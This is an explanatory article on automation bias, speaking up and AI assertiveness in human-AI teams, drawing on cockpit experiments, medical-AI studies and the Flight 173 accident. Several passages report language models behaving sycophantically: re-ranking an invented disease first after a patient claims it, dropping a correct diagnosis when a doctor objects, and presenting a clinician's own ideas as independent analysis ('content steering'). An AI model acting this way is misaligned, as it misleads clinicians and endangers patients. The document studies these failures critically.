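# Deference Failures in Human-AI Teams: Automation Bias, Speaking Up and AI Assertiveness

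## Two directions of deference in a team

Deference means giving up one's own judgement for another's. In a team of a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system, either can defer to the other. A doctor may drop a diagnosis because the software suggests a different one, and the software may drop a diagnosis because the doctor disagrees. Deference is a failure when the abandoned judgement was right.

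Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. The pain runs through to his back and his blood pressure differs between his arms, so the doctor suspects a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. An AI system suggests a heart attack. The doctor assumes that software built on millions of records is more likely to be right, so he accepts that diagnosis and orders blood thinners. But the man's aorta is torn, and blood thinners make a torn aorta bleed more.

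Now suppose the AI suggests the torn aorta and the doctor suspects a heart attack. When the doctor types this into the system, it agrees that a heart attack fits better and moves it to the top of its list. The man gets the same blood thinners. In each version, one member of the team started with the right diagnosis, but the team acted on the wrong one.

### The four starting states

The person and the AI can each be right or wrong before they exchange views, which gives four starting states.

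| Before they confer | If the person yields to the AI | If the AI yields to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Team stays right | Team stays right |
| Only the person right | Team ends wrong | Team ends right |
| Only the AI right | Team ends right | Team ends wrong |
| Both wrong | Team stays wrong | Team stays wrong |

When both partners are right, deferring doesn't change the result. When both are wrong, one may swap its own mistake for the other's, but the team is still wrong. (Two mistaken partners sometimes reach the right answer together, but not by deferring.) Deference changes the result only in the two middle rows, where one partner is right and the other is wrong. Deferring to the other partner loses the right answer if that partner is wrong and saves it if that partner is right.

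Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with the answer of CORA, an AI system that looks up medical sources and cites them. Their counts imply that the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both right in 473 of the 736 decisions and both wrong in 44. Only the physician was right in 48, and only CORA in 171. In those last 219 decisions, about 30% of the total, the outcome could depend on whether the physician deferred to CORA.

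### Why deference is often right

CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of those decisions, while the physicians alone were right in 70.8%. With CORA's help they reached 82.6%. They would have done better by copying its answer every time, but they would have lost the 48 answers that they got right and CORA got wrong. If they had deferred in exactly the cases where CORA was right, they would have scored 94%.

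Whether anyone can reach that higher figure depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could spot, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow the AI if it performs better on average than the person, and never to follow it if it performs worse. Judging case by case helps only if a person can recognise some of the errors. A doctor who follows an AI's wrong advice may therefore have followed a sound policy that unavoidably leads to some mistakes. It is a more serious fault to defer when the available evidence, such as the unequal blood pressure in the example, gave reason not to.

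Experiments with other kinds of software had similar results. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, students with an imperfect automated aid handled 88.67 of 100 events correctly on a simulated flight task and students without one handled 83.68, though the aided students missed more of the events that the aid did not flag. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call a broader form of this tradeoff the lumberjack effect. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), more automation improves results while everything works but makes people more dependent on it, so they may cope worse when something fails.

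AI systems also gain from deferring to people. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave difficult published cases to 21 configurations of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. After reading an expert's reasoning, which included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. After reading the reasoning of a clinician who had missed it, they listed it an average of 5.4 points less often. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain was copying, but copying an expert who is right is useful deference, and an AI system that never deferred would miss that benefit. How much a model should defer in practice also depends on how often the clinicians who use it are right.

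### Names for the failures

Deferring too readily to a machine is usually called automation bias, the tendency to use the machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined the term. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their description of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition covers two kinds of error.

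A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence, as the doctor who accepted the heart attack diagnosis did. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a much larger case, the British Post Office scandal. Faulty accounting software, which was not an AI system, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Users of the software accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, and so accepted the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

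A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. Kahn and colleagues link these errors to driver-assistance systems and describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Omission errors fit the table of starting states less well than commission errors, because a person who relies on a machine to keep watch may never form a judgement to give up.

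People can also defer too little. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses the term self-anchoring bias for a person's tendency to reject correct AI advice and stay with a wrong answer. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used the terms misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for relying on it too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that the causes of under-reliance include people overestimating their own ability and distrusting a machine because of its past errors.

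Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model acting as the clinician had ranked the correct diagnosis first. The simulated patient then said they believed they had "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented, and within one turn the model ranked that disease first.

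Lopez and colleagues describe a form of AI deference that is harder to notice than open agreement. In content steering, an AI absorbs a clinician's suggestions into output that looks like independent analysis. They measure it by comparing the model's list of diagnoses and next steps before and after it receives the clinician's. A doctor who sees only the later list may take it for a second opinion even when much of it repeats their own suggestions.

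Human teams have a related problem called the authority gradient, the difference in rank or perceived expertise that makes a junior member reluctant to contradict a senior one. According to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, the idea began in aviation, with observations of pilots and co-pilots, and entered medicine through the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*. How reluctant people are to speak up depends on the subject. *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that 71% of trainees were willing to raise a safety threat with a senior physician, but only 20% were willing to raise unprofessional behaviour.

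A language model can defer as a nervous junior does, but for a different reason, because it has no career to protect. A user's claimed rank may still affect what a model does. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites three studies from 2026 that tested medical models with users who presented themselves as physicians or other experts.

Assertiveness is how clearly and persistently a team member, human or machine, states a concern or disagreement. Airlines teach it as part of crew resource management (CRM), training in communication, workload sharing and challenge that is meant to help a crew use everything its members know. *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, encourages crew members to argue for the course they think best even if this causes conflict, and to balance assertiveness with respect for authority. Investigators of the 1978 loss of a United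 Airlines DC-8 at Portland found both that the captain had failed to accept input from his crew and that the crew had lacked assertiveness, according to the *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2023) from the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator.

Designers can adjust how firmly an AI system speaks. Assertiveness calibration means matching that firmness to how likely the AI is to be right and how much is at stake.

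The terms for deference in people and in machines developed largely separately. Human-factors researchers named automation bias, with much of the early work on pilots and flight simulations, while AI researchers took up sycophancy as a fault of language models. A few recent papers use the terms for one to describe the other. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the human-factors terms to a language model, which takes the role that people had in the earlier experiments. The model checks software for security flaws with the help of an analysis tool, and the paper examines whether it relies too heavily on the tool's assurances.

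### Measuring the person's side

Schemmer and colleagues turned the two middle rows of the table into a pair of rates. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The rates are:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

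In the CORA study, the physicians' first answer was wrong and CORA's was right in 171 cases. The physicians switched in 110, so RAIR was 110/171, or 64.3%. Their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong in 48 cases. They kept their answer in 31, so RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%. Neither rate includes cases where they agreed with CORA from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell in such cases whether the person relied on the AI's advice or already held the same view.

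A person who relied on the machine perfectly would score 100% on both rates. A person who accepts everything has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and a person who ignores the machine has the reverse. Chanda and colleagues treat a high RAIR with an RSR near zero as the mark of automation bias. By that standard, their physicians did not show automation bias, though they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* sets a more modest standard for appropriate reliance, under which people should accept correct advice more often than they reject it and reject incorrect advice more often than they accept it. The physicians met this standard, which amounts to scoring more than 50% on each rate.

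Either rate can mislead on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Among the 100 participants who saw the advice without any explanation, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR was 29.59%. Participants therefore switched in about 28% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in about 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise and resist wrong advice, but that reading looks too generous, because participants mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy fell from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it.

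If people switch equally often whether the advice is good or bad, RAIR and RSR add up to 100%. The hotel figures add up to about 101% and the physicians' to about 129%, so the physicians were sorting good advice from bad to some degree. They may have done this without noticing anything about the advice itself, by yielding more often when they were wrong because they felt less sure of those answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation, and proposes separating how often people follow advice from how well they tell one situation from another.

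The rates also miss some failures. Calculating them requires an answer recorded before the person sees the AI's advice, so they don't capture the omission errors of people who never looked for themselves. The calculation also assumes that the AI's answer doesn't change. In the version of the emergency-department case where the AI deferred, it had the right diagnosis until the doctor disagreed. A researcher who recorded only the AI's final answer would count both the doctor and the AI as wrong, which would exclude the case from both RAIR and RSR.

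## Why pilots follow automation that is wrong

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, found a way to count both omission and commission errors. They built failures into automated cockpit aids and recorded what people did when an aid missed a problem or recommended the wrong action.

### A false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, during which the engine-monitoring system gave a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all of the pilots shut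 the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the rule but apparently did not notice that they were breaking it. When they described their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they would have expected in a real fire but that the simulator had not shown. A pilot could therefore sincerely report having verified the warning, so self-reports are a poor test of whether someone checked a machine's advice. The pilots may have believed at the time that they saw these cues, or they may have filled them in later to make sense of what they had done.

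All of these pilots had the automated display, so the result doesn't show how much the automation itself contributed. Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

### Students with and without an aid

Skitka's report to NASA describes a cleaner comparison, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates used a desktop simulation of the monitoring work in flying an airliner. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. The map and gauges produced 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to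 respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, or about 41%, while students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges, so ordinary inattention can't explain the gap.

On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, or about 65%. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. This figure has no comparison group because students without the aid couldn't receive its wrong instructions, and some of the errors may have been ordinary slips.

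The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students put both figures at about 82%. They followed it despite believing it was often wrong, so blind faith doesn't explain these results. The aid also didn't free up much attention for other work. Students who had it tracked the target no better than those who didn't, and found the experiment just as difficult. They scored higher overall than the unaided students, but their score was almost exactly what they would have earned by doing only what the aid told them.

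### Shortcuts, attention and shared responsibility

Mosier and Skitka proposed that people use an aid as a shortcut to save effort. Checking every gauge is tedious, and an aid that is nearly always right makes checking seem pointless. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and missed more of the unannounced events (0.44).

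Omission errors suggest that people also watch the instruments less. When a computer announces red gauges, people have less reason to keep checking the gauges themselves, so they can miss one that the computer fails to announce.

People may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the task. They often put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Aviation Today gives the example of clapping and cheering less loudly, and describes Skitka's view that a computer can act as another group member. In the student experiment, students' belief that the aid let them offload responsibility correlated with both commission errors (0.66) and omission errors (0.44). But the students reported this belief after the session, so those who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they did.

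The magazine adds two further possibilities. People tend to obey authority figures, and they may treat a computer as one because they think it is smarter than they are. This would put the machine above the pilot in the authority gradient. Alternatively, a pilot who sees a surprising message may doubt himself and assume he has fallen behind events, when the software has failed.

The right remedy depends on why the pilot followed the automation. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people make these errors. They warn that organisations favour training and changes in procedure, which don't address every cause. A pilot can't correct a confusing display by trying harder, and according to Kahn and colleagues, interface design contributes to automation bias even among trained pilots.

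### Failing to look and failing to see

Skitka next asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to check the other evidence, or check it and discount it. She gave students written scenarios that included both the automation's message and the other evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

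Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so there was no overall preference for the machine. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Two further scenarios, about a car with possible engine trouble and an overheating nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. However, some students in the airliner scenario leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer, with scores clustering around −0.33 and +0.33.

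Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check, because people no longer preferred the machine when they had both readings in front of them. The scenarios don't support a conclusion this strong, because the students read exact reliability figures and had no aircraft to fly while they decided, so they faced few of the demands that make checking difficult in a cockpit.

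Students in the car and reactor stories also tended to prefer action. One source called for a shutdown while the other indicated that nothing was wrong, and students leaned towards the one calling for a shutdown. In the reactor story, the average was 0.36 when that was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The preference was stronger when inaction might release radiation, and in the car story it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the flight simulations, the aid's wrong instructions always called for some action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing. Some of what looked like deference to a machine may therefore have been a preference for doing something. That preference is especially easy to understand in the case of the false fire warning, because ignoring a real fire could be fatal.

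In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention is central to both kinds of error. They linked automation bias to automation complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In their account, a person's attitude to automation, the machine's reliability and the workload together influence how much attention the person gives the raw data. While the machine works well, skipping a check has no bad consequences, so people learn to skip more. They then pay less attention to the instruments and are less able to notice a failure. If they do notice one, they tend to check more again. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove them.

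Eye-tracking data support part of this account. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers whose aid failed to flag two aircraft on conflicting courses. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

Some people look at the evidence and still miss it. Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch (2012) used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to call up the relevant readings, so the computer could record what each person had checked. The researchers identified three ways people came to follow a wrong diagnosis, known as a commission error. Some checked too few readings. Others saw the contradictory readings but discounted them. The rest called up the contradictory readings without taking in what they meant,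 which the researchers compared to "looking but not seeing".

Skitka's two alternatives therefore didn't cover every case. The finding also means that a log of someone's clicks can't establish that they used the information on a screen, even if they opened the right one.

### Which remedies worked

Teaching people about automation bias reduced some of their errors, as did holding students accountable for their decisions. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and neither did reminding people to verify.

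Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second crew member helps, using 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to monitor the display while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unreported events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

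The lack of any benefit is surprising. An average of 1.85 misses out of six is about 31%. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. But partners who depend on the same aid don't fail independently, because both take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Social loafing may have added to the problem. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

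The co-pilots in this experiment were students who also had to do arithmetic. They had no CRM training and couldn't press the buttons themselves, so the result may understate what a trained colleague adds. A companion study at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots too, so a second pilot doesn't eliminate the problem. The study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot reduces it.

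The same student experiment compared three kinds of training:

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the third version made a statistically reliable difference. Students who received it followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those in the first group, though they still followed 43% of them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, which had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. This may be because a trained person can question a wrong instruction, but has nothing to prompt a check when the automation gives no instruction.

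Experiencing a machine's failures may work better than hearing about them. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on the life-support simulation and exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. People who made commission errors tended to check less, but the experiment was too small to establish how many errors the training would prevent. Manzey and colleagues later found that experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than experiencing a reliable aid did.

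The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

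Unlike students in a laboratory, who normally answer to nobody, pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's demand for accountability may have added little. Pilots who felt more accountable also checked more, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to do both.

Later results have not been much more encouraging. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the interventions tested by then, including those aimed at verification, had achieved little.

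### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

People can trust an alarm in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert sounds. (In RAIR, reliance has the broader meaning of accepting an AI's advice in general.) Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance to omission errors.

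How far each is justified depends on different facts about the alarm. Compliance should depend on how often an alarm signals a real problem, and reliance on how often silence means that all is well. Suppose an engine monitor makes 1,000 checks and a fault is present in 10 of them. The designer can set the alarm to sound at the slightest irregularity or only at a clear one:

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
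|---|---|---|
| Faults announced, out of 10 | 10 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 990 | 40 | 4 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 20% | 67% |
| Chance that silence is correct | 100% | 99.8% |

The sensitive setting catches every fault, but four out of five of its alarms are false. In safety-related work, designers usually choose low thresholds to miss as few critical events as possible, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Frequent false alarms can lead people to respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. With the less sensitive setting, silence is correct 99.8% of the time. A person watching for the two missed faults would have to sit through 986 uneventful checks, which helps explain why people stop watching.

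Experiments largely support the distinction between compliance and reliance. In *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. The second result is probably because people who can't trust an aid's silence must keep checking the gauges, which leaves less time for the other tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared a perfect aid, no aid and two aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. They tracked where participants looked, and the results were consistent with separate effects on compliance and reliance.

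False alarms can do wider damage than misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two, and in this line of experiments false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Other researchers have found that each kind of error affects both responses to some degree. False alarms may have the wider effect because people notice them when they investigate, but may never learn about a miss.

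A sensitive alarm can be useful even if people don't believe every alert, because it rarely misses anything and so lets them look away between alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as alerts became more likely to be false, but did better on their other task.

The cry-wolf effect is less consistent outside these experiments. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined warnings that aircraft might come too close together. Expert reviewers judged almost all of the warnings false, 313 in total. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 reported higher workload and 10 reported poorer awareness of the traffic. But in records of 497 such warnings at five air traffic control facilities, 47% were false, and a facility's rate of false warnings was not linked to how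 often its controllers failed to respond. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves, so they may be able to pick out the real warnings.

Research on driving has also produced mixed results. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) ignored imperfect warning sounds whether the sounds were more or less reliable. The paper describes earlier simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. It also mentions a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

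Making the machine more accurate should reduce the total number of errors, but it won't remove the lumberjack effect, in which people cope worse with failures of more capable automation. This is because a machine with fewer false alarms and fewer misses gives people good reason to act when it sounds an alarm and to assume all is well when it doesn't.

### How far the cockpit results apply

The strongest comparisons come from students who had no professional training and risked nothing by making a mistake. The pilots' response to the false fire warning suggests that training and experience don't eliminate automation bias, and in one of Mosier's studies experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. But the pilots were in a simulator, so shutting down a healthy engine endangered nobody.

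The automation in these experiments also failed far more often than it would in an aircraft. Skitka's aid was silent or wrong on 12 of 100 events, and the students knew that it might fail. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that people learn to skip checks while a machine works well, rarer failures would be harder to catch, and people may make more omission errors with real equipment than they did in the laboratory. High stakes would tend to reduce those errors, and the experiments can't settle which effect is larger.

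The simulations also made errors unusually easy to identify. The correct answer was on the same screen as the aid, and the researchers had told participants that the gauges were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it made a mistake. Real instruments can fail, and pilots sometimes have no time to compare them. They must follow certain automated warnings at once, such as instructions to avoid a collision. In medicine, the evidence against an AI's diagnosis may be a symptom that fits several diseases, so an experimenter can't always call accepting the diagnosis a mistake, even when it turns out to be wrong.

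The aids announced an event or gave an instruction, but couldn't explain it, revise it or answer questions about it. A pilot who doubted the fire warning had to look for evidence elsewhere, but a doctor who doubts a language model can ask the model itself and may get a persuasive defence of a wrong answer.

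## Why crew members stay silent, and what assertiveness training changed

People defer to mistaken colleagues as well as to mistaken machines. Aviation's best-known example is United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 that ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978. Researchers have since based a test for AI models on it. The cockpit voice recorder captured what the first officer (the co-pilot) and the flight engineer said about fuel while the captain dealt with another problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) included the transcript in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979).

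### The fuel remarks on Flight 173

When the crew lowered the landing gear shortly after 17:00, they heard a loud thump and felt the aircraft swing to the right. The green light for the nose wheel came on, but the other lights didn't. A corroded part had let the right main wheels fall freely, which disabled a switch in the indicator system. The wheels were down and locked, as markers on the wings showed. The captain still chose to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew ran checks and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a possible crash landing. The aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, enough for about an hour.

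At 17:46, the first officer asked the flight engineer how much fuel was left, and the engineer said 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later, the first officer asked the captain, who gave the same figure. At 17:50, the captain asked the flight engineer to work out the landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel left. "Fifteen minutes?" asked the first officer. The flight engineer said, "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here."

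He was right, because fifteen more minutes would burn 3,300 pounds of fuel and leave less than 2,000. But he then gave a landing weight that assumed 3,000 pounds of fuel, much as the captain had asked. The captain told him to tell the company they would land with about 4,000.

At 17:56, the first officer asked about fuel again and learned that 4,000 pounds remained. The captain then sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin preparations. Just after 18:01, with the airport about five miles away, the first officer accepted an air traffic control instruction to turn away from it, and nobody objected. A minute later the flight engineer said, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." The captain said "Okay" and explained what to do if the landing gear collapsed on touchdown.

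The crew spent several more minutes on the gear warning horn and the brakes. At 18:06, the first officer said they were losing an engine. The captain twice asked why, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." The other engines failed over the next seven minutes, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb at about 18:15. Ten of the 189 people on board died, including the flight engineer.

Before the first engine failed, the two junior men mostly asked how much fuel was left or stated the amount. Neither said how many minutes of fuel that meant or told the captain to land. According to the NTSB, the first officer expressed a direct view only after the engine failed, when he said to get the aircraft on the ground. United's operations manual already required crew members to tell the captain at once about any departure from safe practice.

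They may not have been holding back. The investigators concluded that the two men had failed "either to fully comprehend" how critical the fuel was or to get their concern across. The investigators also believed that a crew who understood the situation would have mentioned the time remaining. After the engines had begun to fail, the flight engineer said that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden", which supports the view that he hadn't understood the situation earlier. Assertiveness training can't help someone who hasn't yet realized there is a problem.

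The captain may also have been reassured by his crew's silence, which can mislead in the same way as silence from an alarm. The investigators pointed out that a captain who takes a first officer's inaction as confirmation of his own judgement may become more confident in a mistake.

### From hint to command

Linguists call it mitigation when a speaker makes a statement or request more tentative and less likely to offend. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, illustrate it with requests to close a window. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is softer, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is softer still. They coded 1,725 utterances from the cockpit transcripts of eight airline accidents, including Portland, and tested their hypotheses on the utterances about operating the flight.

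Crew members softened their requests more when they spoke to a superior. Others were less likely to take up a new topic if the speaker had softened the remark that introduced it. Among 62 proposals for action that needed the captain's approval, those that didn't get it had been softened more, on average, than those that did.

This doesn't prove that soft wording caused captains to ignore good suggestions. A speaker may soften a suggestion because he is unsure of it, and the captain may reject it because it is poor. The researchers also chose transcripts in which coordination had visibly broken down, and had no safe flights for comparison.

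The researchers found that crews spoke more directly in an emergency, but they counted an emergency as beginning only when the whole crew, including the captain, was attending to it. A junior member who alone has noticed a danger may still speak indirectly when directness would help most.

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how rank affects wording. They asked 157 male pilots from three US airlines to write down exactly what they would say to a colleague who was making a mistake, such as flying towards a thunderstorm. Captains responded to a first officer's mistake, and first officers to a captain's. The researchers sorted the requests into six forms, shown here roughly from least to most direct, with an equivalent for Flight 173.

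| Form | Example from the study | Equivalent for Flight 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." (actual remark) |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to land soon." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "When would you like to start the approach?" |
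| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's head for the runway." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to start the approach now." |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Turn towards the airport." |

Captains most often gave commands, which made up 47% of their requests in low-risk situations and 63% in high-risk ones. First officers most often hinted, even when the risk was high, though their use of crew obligation statements then rose from 4% to 16%. In high-risk situations, they were also less direct about mistakes that would be highly embarrassing for the captain. Pilots from three European countries differed by rank in the same way, though less strongly. In a comparison of American men and women, rank affected directness but gender did not.

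The pilots were writing on paper, with no captain in the next seat, so first officers may soften their words even more in flight.

In a further study, 63 pilots rated how well each form would work on them. Captains and first officers both preferred crew obligation statements to commands, even when the risk was high, so first officers don't necessarily need to speak like captains. Both groups also rated requests more highly when the speaker gave a reason, and giving one didn't make the request seem less direct. A good model for a first officer would therefore be "We need to start the approach now, because we have twelve minutes of fuel."

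Captains also rated hints from first officers as more effective than commands, which seems to conflict with the accident transcripts. One explanation is that Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective request as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew. The captains had also just read a description of the problem, so they knew what each hint referred to. A hint works only if the listener can supply the missing conclusion, and a captain who is preoccupied, as the captain of Flight 173 was with his landing gear, may not be able to.

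### How crew resource management developed

After Portland, the NTSB recommended teaching captains the merits of participative management and training other crew members in assertiveness. NASA held a workshop in 1979 on research that traced most crashes to human error in communication, decision making and leadership. The training that followed was called cockpit resource management, and later crew resource management (CRM).

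United Airlines launched the first comprehensive American crew resource management programme in 1981, according to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999). It borrowed heavily from a corporate management course. Pilots diagnosed their own managerial styles in seminars, and early courses at various airlines included games such as choosing which supplies they would need to survive if lost on the moon. The courses aimed to make junior crew less timid and captains less authoritarian, but gave little guidance on what to do in a cockpit. Some pilots dismissed them as "charm school".

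From the mid-1980s, courses focused more on the crew as a group and on practical matters such as briefings and decisions. In the 1990s, airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, and some added material on cockpit automation. The US regulator began a voluntary scheme that required participating airlines to build CRM into technical training and let crews practise whole flights in a simulator. Several airlines added specific CRM behaviours to their checklists.

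Helmreich and colleagues thought the original purpose of CRM, preventing errors, had become obscure. When they asked crews what CRM was, crews typically answered that it helped people work together better, without mentioning error prevention. They proposed presenting it as error management, in which everyone makes mistakes and a crew's job is to avoid them, catch them early and limit the damage from the rest. This could make a challenge easier to accept, because a captain who expects to make mistakes has less reason to hear a correction as an insult.

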